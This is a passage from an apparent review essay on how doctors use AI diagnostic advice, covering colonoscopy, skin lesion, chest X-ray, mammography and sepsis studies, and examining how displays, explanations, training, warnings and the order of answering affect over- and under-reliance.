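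Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for the label "adenoma". That label should have raised an endoscopist's estimate of the chance of adenoma from 63% to only 70%, so she would have lost little by ignoring it. The label "non-adenoma" was more informative and should have lowered her estimate to 26%. Pathologists sometimes mistake tiny adenomas for normal tissue, which could make the AI look worse than it is, but Lagström and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap between their results and earlier ones.

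Endoscopists at a hospital in Como, Italy, corrected some of this over-calling. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* reports that GI Genius alone correctly identified 38.1% of the polyps that were not adenomas, compared with 58.9% for assisted endoscopists. Overall accuracy was 80.5% for the AI and 83.0% for the assisted endoscopists, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's figures exclude polyps without a prediction, and the endoscopists' figures include only high-confidence diagnoses. The endoscopists could also switch to blue light and consider the polyp's location, so they had good reason to overrule the AI sometimes. But the study had no unassisted arm, so it can't show whether the AI's advice helped them.

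A Montreal study that did include unassisted diagnoses found no clear benefit from AI assistance. *Computer-assisted versus unassisted optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps* (Oleksiw, Medawar and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,827 small polyps in routine practice. Endoscopists recognised 85.6% of adenomas with AI assistance and 83.8% without it, while the AI's own output was right for 76.1%. Following the AI more closely would have made these endoscopists miss more adenomas. The comparison was not randomised, because AI use depended on whether the room had it and whether the endoscopist wanted it.

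Doctors in Montreal also made mistakes when they overruled the AI. In *Human-machine interaction in optical polyp diagnosis*, Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026) examined 754 polyps that an AI had labelled either neoplastic (a group that includes adenomas) or hyperplastic (usually harmless). When endoscopists accepted the AI's label, it was right 89.1% of the time for "neoplastic" but only 68.7% of the time for "hyperplastic". When they rejected a correct "hyperplastic" label, they wrongly chose "sessile serrated lesion" in 29.5% of cases. Sessile serrated lesions are flat growths that can become cancerous and look much like hyperplastic polyps. The AI could not give that diagnosis, so endoscopists who suspected such a lesion had to reject the AI's label.

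The same problem complicates the only randomised trial covered here that compared assisted endoscopists with the AI alone, *Comparing endoscopist diagnosis of colorectal polyps assisted by artificial intelligence* (Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues, 2024). The two were about equally accurate, but the AI alone came closer to the follow-up dates that histology would have set, according to MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*. In *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, Rex regards one of the trial's findings as an artefact of letting endoscopists predict sessile serrated lesions, which nobody can reliably tell from hyperplastic polyps at this size.

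None of the live studies reproduces the gain from the videos. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, concludes that AI diagnoses polyps in images better than non-experts but not better than experts, and that studies during real colonoscopies have not shown a significant improvement from assistance. This doesn't refute Reverberi and colleagues' account of how endoscopists weigh advice, because even perfect weighting would improve diagnosis little if the AI had little to add. So far, an unclear diagnosis has little effect on patients, because most of these polyps still go to a pathologist.

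### Boxes that endoscopists ignore

Colonoscopy AI is also used for a simpler task, drawing a box around anything that might be a polyp. As with the old mammogram prompts, most boxes are false. Introzzi and colleagues cite a figure of about 27 false boxes per colonoscopy, which experienced endoscopists usually dismiss quickly. But the review also cites an analysis in which detection systems cut the share of missed adenomas by 65%, so endoscopists in those trials must have acted on many of the correct boxes.

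Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, note that several trials in ordinary clinics, including their own, failed to reproduce the benefit. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that early-career endoscopists often responded to every box, while mid-career endoscopists consulted the boxes selectively. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using the system because they found the boxes distracting and saw little benefit.

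Endoscopists ignoring the AI's boxes is only one possible reason for the disappointing results. Introzzi and colleagues describe two studies that found no benefit, in which the researchers suspected the opposite problem, that endoscopists had relied on the AI and inspected the bowel less carefully. The AI can't box a polyp that the camera never passes over. Interviews and overall detection rates can't separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to record whole procedures and count the real polyps that the AI boxed but the endoscopist passed by.

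## How displays of probability, confidence and explanation change the weight given to AI

The endoscopists made better use of a flickering label than the radiologists did of an exact percentage, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to show whether the display mattered. Other experiments have kept the AI the same and changed only what people see.

### Seven probabilities, one probability or similar images

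In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries to diagnose magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the rest were dermatologists in training or general practitioners. Each batch of 28 images contained four lesions from each of seven categories, three malignant and four benign. Participants diagnosed an image, saw one kind of support, and then diagnosed the image again.

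Three of the displays came from the same neural network. One gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, and another gave a single probability that the lesion was malignant, such as 84%. The third showed similar images from a database, along with their known diagnoses. A fourth display showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis, and did not use AI.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the seven probabilities. Showing the earlier raters' answers in the same format also helped. Accuracy did not improve with the single probability or the similar images. Those two displays also gave participants a second look at the image, so a second look can't explain the gain from the seven probabilities.

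The single probability of malignancy did not fit the question. Suppose a doctor can't decide whether a lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma. Both are skin cancers, so a malignancy probability of 84% doesn't help her choose between them (its likelihood ratio is about 1). Tschandl and colleagues point out that the same figure might be useful if she only had to decide whether to take a biopsy. The mismatch with the question can't be the whole explanation, because the figure should still have helped participants who confused a melanoma with a harmless mole.

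The similar images contained more relevant information, but participants had to extract it themselves. The display showed four images for each diagnosis, so a doctor had to compare up to 28 small pictures with the lesion and judge which group it resembled most. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on this display, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities. They enlarged few pictures and looked at fewer as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues caution that a better design might still help.

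Participants seem to have used the seven probabilities mainly as a ranking. When they changed their diagnosis, they nearly always switched to the AI's first choice. They were more likely to switch if the AI gave that choice a much higher probability than their original diagnosis, and they often kept a diagnosis that the AI ranked second or third. Using the probabilities this way takes much less arithmetic than the chest X-ray task did.

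Participants also switched less often when they were confident, changing 14.7% of those diagnoses and 37.5% of the others. A fast answer counted as a confident one. The most experienced participants gained nothing from the AI when they were confident, because they were usually right already.

Individual participants with AI support don't seem to have been more accurate than the AI alone, although the paper's abstract says that good AI support made diagnosis more accurate than either the AI or physicians alone. The AI's accuracy was 80.3% on the full set of test images, many of which were ordinary moles. If each diagnosis counts equally, as it did in the batches, its accuracy was 77.7%, slightly above the 77.0% of assisted participants. The abstract's claim seems to rest on an analysis that pooled many people's answers with the AI's probabilities and reached 81.0%. Still, the participants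 closed nearly all the gap between themselves and the AI, which few doctors in the earlier sections did.

They also followed the AI when it was wrong. In a second experiment with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the outputs so that a random incorrect diagnosis had the highest probability. The AI's real output improved accuracy by a median of 9.5%, and the altered output reduced it by a median of 6.3%. Beginners and experts both did worse with the altered output. The display contained no sign of the error, because it showed the wrong diagnosis with the same high probability the right one would have had.

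### Marked regions and typical examples

A probability shows how confident an AI is in its diagnosis but not why. An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis. The participants were 220 American physicians, most of them still in training, including 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. They read the X-rays of eight patients from the earlier experiments with CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson, and received advice from a fictional AI called ChestAId. The advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two, as in the first of those experiments.

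Half of the explanations were local, with a box on the X-ray marking the region behind the diagnosis. The others were global, showing a typical X-ray of the suggested disease with a statement that the AI had found the two images similar. Each physician saw only one kind of explanation. Physicians looked at the X-ray first, then saw the advice and accepted, modified or rejected it.

| | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
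| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right, with a marked region | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Physician right, with a typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on the advice, with a marked region | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Seconds spent on the advice, with a typical example | 22.7 | 23.5 |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw a marked region were right 7.5 percentage points more often than those who saw examples. When it was wrong, they were right 2.5 points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether marking a region improved accuracy or showing examples reduced it. The earlier experiment, in which arrows marked the relevant area and all the advice was correct, suggests that marking a region does help.

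Three-quarters of the advice was correct, so these figures give an overall accuracy of about 75.5% with marked regions and 70.5% with examples. A physician who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%. On these figures, marked regions would be the better display for any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. Only about 430 answers followed wrong advice, however, so the true harm from marked regions in those cases could be larger. A rough confidence interval from the published counts includes a loss of up to 11 points relative to examples. With a loss that large, marked regions would be better only if the AI was right about 60% of the time or more.

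The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, the agreement between a physician's final diagnosis and the advice, divided by the time she spent considering it. Physicians agreed faster with advice explained by marked regions than with advice explained by examples, whether it was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, the marked regions sped up agreement without improving accuracy. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification and warn that it could lead physicians to accept more of the AI's errors.

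I am less sure that the measure captures a lack of verification. A box on an X-ray takes less time to inspect than an example X-ray, so a physician could agree faster after checking just as carefully. The results for individual patients also suggest that some physicians used the boxes to check. One patient had a broken rib, which is easy to miss but easier to confirm if you know where to look. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians shown a box got this diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those shown an example X-ray. For a patient with a collapsed right lung, almost everyone was right with either display.

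### What stated confidence added

ChestAId also gave a confidence score between 65% and 94% for each diagnosis. The researchers chose this number at random, so it did not predict whether the advice was correct. The experiment can show whether a stated confidence score influences physicians, but not whether an accurate one would help them tell correct advice from incorrect.

When the advice was correct, marked regions helped non-radiologists more than examples did, but only if the stated confidence was 80% or higher. For radiologists, marked regions had a clear advantage only when the confidence was below 80%. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially impressed by a precise box shown with high confidence, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of an example shown with low confidence.

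This pattern came from a three-way interaction that was only just significant after correction for multiple tests, so it needs to be replicated. At high confidence, the boxes in the explanations were also tighter and the example X-rays were more typical of the disease, so the physicians may have responded to the pictures more than to the number.

Neither the kind of explanation nor the stated confidence significantly affected how useful physicians reported finding the advice or how sure they reported being of their own diagnosis.

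### Trust in explanations and accuracy with them

Many studies of explanations ask doctors whether they trust the AI more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, covered seven medical imaging studies. Four found that explanations increased trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. More trust is an improvement only if doctors had been giving the AI too little weight. Trust also doesn't always affect what doctors do. The radiologists who rated CHEST-AI's advice lower than Dr. Johnson's did not noticeably use it less.

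Explanations may raise trust for a poor reason. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested an AI that named the lesion features behind its diagnosis. When clinicians and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, the clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if it gave the same reasons they had (a correlation of 0.087 across 871 images). A clinician who became more confident because the reasons matched might be counting the same features twice, although shared reasons do suggest that the AI isn't relying on something irrelevant. The correlation is too weak for this to matter much on average.

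*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, also from 2024, reports a more encouraging result for radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw the AI's output with an explanation had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw it without one. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that rate is the sensitivity, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms, with specificity rising from about 68% to 77%.

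Explanations also differ in which mistakes they expose. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation for an AI that judges how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, readers said that highlighting on the image let them check individual lesions and notice when the AI got one wrong, but didn't show how the AI reached the overall stage. Readers most trusted the explanation that resembled clinical reasoning, though it took more effort to follow. A more abstract display often reduced their trust. These findings are readers' impressions. An explanation that feels like clinical reasoning could be just as persuasive when the stage is wrong.

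### Marks that appear only on request

In all these experiments, the AI's output appeared whether or not the doctor wanted it. Dutch researchers instead hid each mark made by the older kind of mammography software until the reader clicked on that spot. The reader then saw the spot's outline and a score for how suspicious it was, coloured from yellow to red. If the software hadn't marked the spot, nothing appeared.

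The researchers designed this system to correct decision errors, since a score gives the reader some new evidence about a spot she has already examined. It can't correct search errors, because a reader won't click on a cancer she has overlooked.

The earlier of the two experiments, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), had nine readers, four of them screening radiologists. They read 120 mammograms, including 40 with a cancer that the original screening had missed, both with and without the system. The researchers measured the share of cancers that readers located while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of the healthy women. This share rose from 25.1% without the system to 34.8% with it, and reading took no longer.

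Most of the gain came from the five readers who weren't radiologists, who improved from 25.2% to 39.2%. The four radiologists improved as a group from 24.9% to 29.3%, though one of them got worse.

The researchers also calculated how readers would have done if a computer had taken a weighted average of their score and the software's for each spot they reported. This would have raised the radiologists to 32.7%, so using the display themselves gave them a little over half of that gain. The other readers did better with the display than with the formula, possibly because the formula could only rescore spots they had already reported, while clicking could lead them to report new ones. With so few readers, either difference could be due to chance.

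When the marks were hidden, readers uncovered an average of 272 of the 546 false marks and about 33 of the 41 correct ones, so the share of visible marks that were on a cancer rose from 7% to 11%. This improvement is modest, which suggests that the score also helped readers, not just the shorter list of marks.

This experiment did not include ordinary prompts, but *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared them directly with marks shown on request. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice, once with each. Their score was roughly the average share of cancers they located while the false-alarm rate stayed below 20%. It was 0.57 without help, did not change with prompts, and rose to 0.62 with marks on request.

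The two displays differed in scoring and timing as well as in who decided when a mark appeared. Yee notes in *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* that the prompts were outlines without scores, while each mark shown on request came with one. Readers also recorded their findings before they switched the prompts on, but could consult the hidden marks while still deciding. The improvement could be due to requesting the marks, the score or the timing. Hupse and colleagues think the score was important because it usually matched the reader's own view, and readers took a closer look when it didn't.

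Both experiments measured performance at a fixed range of false-alarm rates, so their results combine the help from correct marks with any harm from false ones. Their cases also included far more cancers than ordinary screening would.

### A yes or no in place of a number

A score helped the mammogram readers more than a plain mark, but sometimes less detail works better. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested this outside medicine on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists decided whether to approve real loan applications, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct decision. An AI had estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. Depending on the condition, the specialists saw this number, only whether it was above a threshold, or nothing from the AI. Each specialist made ten decisions in every condition.

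| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's probability | 70% |
| Application and whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether it was above 70% | 67% |
| AI alone | 82% |

Showing the specialists the probability did not make them significantly more accurate than giving them no help. Replacing it with a yes-or-no answer, using a 50% cutoff, raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, or by 3 after adjustment for the difficulty of the applications. The specialists also decided about 3 seconds faster. A yes-or-no answer with a cutoff of 30% or 70% was no better than no help.

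People who discount a probability can do better with less information, because they may act differently on "60%" than on "above 50%", even though the first implies the second. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the full number is the best display for someone who uses it correctly.

Suppose a doctor has no information beyond what the AI uses, and should treat a patient whenever the AI's probability is above 50%. She discounts the AI, so a reading of 60% leaves her believing 45%, and a reading of 90% leaves her believing 65%. Of ten patients, five have readings of 60% and five have readings of 90%. If she sees the numbers, she treats only the five patients at 90%. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell the two groups apart, so her belief for each patient is the average of 45% and 65%, or 55%. She therefore treats all ten, which is correct because all their readings are above 50%.

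The display works by grouping readings that she would wrongly ignore with stronger readings that she would act on. It can also backfire. If eight of the ten patients had a reading of 60% and only two had 90%, her average belief would be 49% and she would treat nobody, whereas she would have treated the two with 90% if she had seen the numbers.

A designer who knew what each doctor had concluded on her own could always choose a yes-or-no display that worked better than showing the probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that, without this knowledge, a good threshold for "yes" is usually the probability at which the AI alone would change its decision. In the experiment this was 50%, because wrongly approving a loan and wrongly refusing one cost the specialist the same. A threshold of 30% fails because "yes" then includes many applicants who probably won't repay.

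In medicine, missing a disease and raising a false alarm are rarely equally bad. The typical radiologist in the chest X-ray experiment recommended treatment or follow-up at any probability above about 33%, so a yes-or-no display with a 50% cutoff would not have matched the threshold for that decision. The old mammogram prompts were also a kind of yes-or-no display, with a threshold so low that nearly all the marks were false.

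The loan specialists also had nothing to add to the AI, which had all the information in the application and more. A doctor who knows something the AI doesn't would lose more by seeing only a yes or no. If the patient's history makes the disease unlikely, a reading of 51% should hardly worry her, but a reading of 99% might justify a test. The yes-or-no display that helped the loan specialists would hide that difference. Participants in the skin lesion experiment lost information in a similar way when a single malignancy figure replaced the seven probabilities.

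The benefit may not extend to every task without such extra knowledge, either. In fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found no advantage in replacing the AI's number with a three-colour signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that their participants were experienced specialists, whereas the fact-checkers were recruited online, but the tasks and displays also differed.

The best threshold may also vary from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from the specialists' past decisions that individual thresholds would add another 2.5 percentage points, and they have registered a second experiment to test this (*Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, 2025). Letting people choose their own display would probably achieve less. At the end of the first experiment, 69 of the 149 specialists asked for the number, 45 for a yes or no, and 35 for no AI. Half of those who had done best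 with a yes or no asked for the number.

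## Training, workflow changes and cues meant to correct reliance

Besides improving how AI advice is displayed, hospitals can try to change how doctors respond to it, for example by training them, warning them about doubtful advice or asking for their own diagnosis first. Researchers have often designed such measures to stop doctors from following wrong advice. These measures may not help doctors who ignore correct advice, or may lead them to ignore more of it.

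### Accepting more correct advice but no more wrong advice

A measure meant to correct under-reliance should lead a doctor to accept more correct advice without also accepting more wrong advice. Her overall rate of agreement with the AI can't show whether this has happened. Suppose that she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients, and the AI is right about 70 of them. This invented example shows what two training courses might do:

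| | Correct advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | All advice accepted | Final diagnoses right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No course | 35 | 6 | 41 | 59 |
| Course on checking advice | 49 | 3 | 52 | 76 |
| Course on trusting the AI | 37 | 15 | 52 | 52 |
| Always giving way to the AI | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

Both courses raise her acceptance of advice from 41 cases to 52, but the course on checking leads to 17 more right diagnoses and the course on trust leads to seven fewer. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise even if she stops judging the advice. If she always accepts the advice, she gets 70 right, 11 more than with no course. Her patients still benefit while the AI is this accurate, but if it were right in only 30 of the disagreements, she would get 30 right.

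Some doctors who agree with wrong AI advice would have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), while physicians who had not seen it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

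*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording each physician's answer before and after the advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own. When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%).

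Sources that seemed to support CORA's answer went with more use of its advice, whether it was right or wrong:

| | No source judged supportive | At least one source judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources at random, so a physician who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Relying more on supported answers was also reasonable, because on questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supportive source and 66% when they didn't. However, a convincing source made it hard for physicians to reject the answers that were still wrong.

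### Traffic lights and other warnings

Physicians who have learned about the limits of chatbots still follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

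Average scores were 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the errors lowered scores on the other cases by about 28 points. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped.

A warning on doubtful recommendations might work better than a training course. For example, a hospital could show a red light when other AI models disagree with the chatbot and a green one when they agree. But even if physicians scored higher on average with the light, that wouldn't show they had become better at judging advice.

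In a hypothetical trial, half the recommendations are wrong and physicians with the light score 10 points higher than those without it. They could do this by scoring 20 points higher when the recommendation is wrong and the same when it is right. They could also become suspicious of all recommendations, scoring 30 points higher when the recommendation is wrong but 10 points lower when it is right. If the chatbot were wrong in only one case out of ten, the first pattern would raise the overall score by 2 points and the second would lower it by 6.

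A green light might also persuade a hesitant physician to accept good advice, but this could be confirmed only from her results on cases where the recommendation was correct. A light based on other models does not protect against mistakes that all the models share.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in ordinary care at a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It compares clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. The tool used GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concern, yellow offered advice that the clinician could ignore, and red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

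An earlier version gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the new version made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, which meant one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits. The share of patients who later said they were not feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

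The benefit grew after Penda Health, which runs the clinics, began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. This is some of the best evidence that a hospital can reduce under-reliance, but Penda was also improving the tool during the first weeks. The share of visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult. Korom and colleagues, who work for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the tool. The clinicians may also have learned to write fuller notes, since leaving out a vital sign was enough to trigger a warning.

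### Praise of the AI and knowledge of one's own record

If doctors discount AI because they think poorly of it, a hospital might try to improve their opinion of it. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tested this approach on 92 radiologists. Some watched a video about AI's strengths in medicine, its weaknesses or both, and some watched none. Other groups also saw no video but received different explanations of the AI's suggestions. Everyone rated each breast in the same 15 pairs of mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers made up the 30 suggestions, one for each breast, and made 8 of them wrong.

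Neither the videos nor the explanations significantly affected the radiologists' errors. Overall, they gave the right rating for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. The wrong suggestions were always for the same eight breasts, so harder images may explain part of that gap. With seven groups of about 13 radiologists each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the videos. Most participants hardly looked at the fullest explanation, a chart of the features behind the suggestion. They opened it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

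In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), a study of lung nodules on CT scans, the type of introductory tutorial also did not significantly affect whether radiologists changed their assessments after seeing the AI's output. They changed their estimate of the chance of cancer in 32 of 140 assessments and their advice on follow-up in 12. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, radiologists underweighted the AI's advice even after reading that it performed at or near expert level.

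A doctor's beliefs about herself may matter as well. Martin used data from all 227 radiologists in that experiment to compare each one's accuracy without AI with her average confidence in her own diagnoses. Suppose two radiologists are both right about 90% of findings, but one is 91% confident on average and the other 97%. Martin counts the first as better calibrated, because the gap between her confidence and her accuracy is one point instead of seven. (This is a simpler measure than the calibration described in the first section.)

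Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated gained more from AI. Each standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). This is small, but close to the average gain from AI of 0.52 points. Less accurate radiologists also gained more when calibration was held constant. Without an adjustment for accuracy, calibration did not predict the gain.

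The association is fragile. It was 0.15 points and not significant among the 33 Vietnamese radiologists, but 0.81 points among the 35 who read each case without the AI and then with it. It was also not significant when Martin used a measure closer to the usual meaning of calibration. An earlier experiment by Caplin and colleagues, in which lay people judged ages from photographs, found the same pattern.

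If the association is causal, feedback on a doctor's own record could show her where she is less reliable than she thinks. A radiologist who learned that she was right about 95% of fractures but only 70% of early pneumonias would know to be less confident in her judgment of early pneumonias. Praise of the AI can't show her this, and it gives her a reason to accept more of the AI's advice in general, including the wrong advice.

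Kovach and colleagues' experiment with faces fits this idea. Their estimates suggest that people gave the AI less weight when they were more confident in their own first answers, and more weight when they believed it was more accurate. But neither Kovach and colleagues nor Martin tested whether people use AI better after getting feedback on their own record. Martin's measure also averages over all findings, so it can't show whether it helps people to know which findings they tend to get wrong.

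### Practice cases and feedback

Clinicians can learn to trust an AI too much if it makes no mistakes while they practice with it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists correctly rated 80% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 20% of those with wrong ones. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Because every radiologist began with ten correct suggestions, the experiment doesn't show how much this contributed to the lower accuracy, but a hospital could easily include some AI errors in its practice cases.

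Feedback doesn't guarantee that doctors will notice an AI's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

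The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise it.

Because the physicians treated most of the patients labeled "highly sensitive", they had little evidence for checking the labels. A physician who treated 27 of these 30 patients saw how only three fared without the drug. Among the other patients she had 13 untreated cases for comparison, and her estimate of the drug's effect was about right. Similarly, a radiologist who dismisses AI alerts seldom finds out what further tests would have shown. Feedback therefore has to include the cases in which she didn't follow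 the advice, such as the missed cancers that Nishikawa suggested clinics review.

### Answering before or after the AI

Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's is a simple way to make them think for themselves, but it may also make them reluctant to change their minds. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the output and could revise them.

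Those who answered first hardly revised anything. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and only 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. The order made little difference to overall accuracy or to the time they took. For the findings on which radiologists usually agree, and for which the right answer is therefore most certain, Fogliato and colleagues separated good advice from bad:

| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
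| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the AI's output with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's output somewhat reduced reliance on wrong advice, but it also reduced reliance on correct advice. At these rates, seeing the output immediately is better if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, but the differences are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

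Other clinicians have revised their first answers far more readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw the AI's diagnosis. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own (79%), and 379 of those diagnoses were right. Professors accepted it less often (66%) than doctors in training (80% to 84%). Across all 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones. Giving a first answer therefore doesn't have to make doctors unwilling to change it, at least when the AI is usually right in the disagreements.

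Studies that directly compare showing clinicians the AI's advice first with having them answer first have conflicting results. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, found that clinicians did better when they saw the advice first. They gave 44 cardiology residents and specialists 20 recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs), with advice from a simulated AI. Those who saw the advice first were right about 82% to 83% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% for those who answered first. In a second experiment, with 12 radiologists and 240 knee scans, seeing the advice first also led to better results overall, but the order made little difference when the advice came without an explanation. The difference arose mainly because radiologists who had answered first did worse when they also saw a map of the regions behind the AI's diagnosis.

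*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite. In its experiment, physicians thought aloud while they made diagnoses, and those who saw the AI's advice after their own first diagnosis were the most accurate. They also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes another experiment in which physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its advice before forming a view.

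Seeing the advice first tends to increase deference, but whether this helps depends on the quality of the advice and on how carefully the doctor then examines the case. In the chatbot trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score. Much of the earlier evidence came from lay participants. Fogliato and colleagues cite three such experiments. Answering before seeing the advice reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, slightly improved predictions in another and made no difference in the third. In other experiments, lay participants performed better when they had to request the advice or wait for it, but they took longer.

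Having the AI read first and a doctor second is a larger change to the workflow. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) tested this on the mammograms of 220 women. Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI instead of a radiologist. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, probably because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

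Another approach is to give advice that leaves more of the decision to the doctor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tried this with 228 American critical care physicians. The physicians chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure in six difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

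| What the physician saw | Best-rated decisions | If she had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

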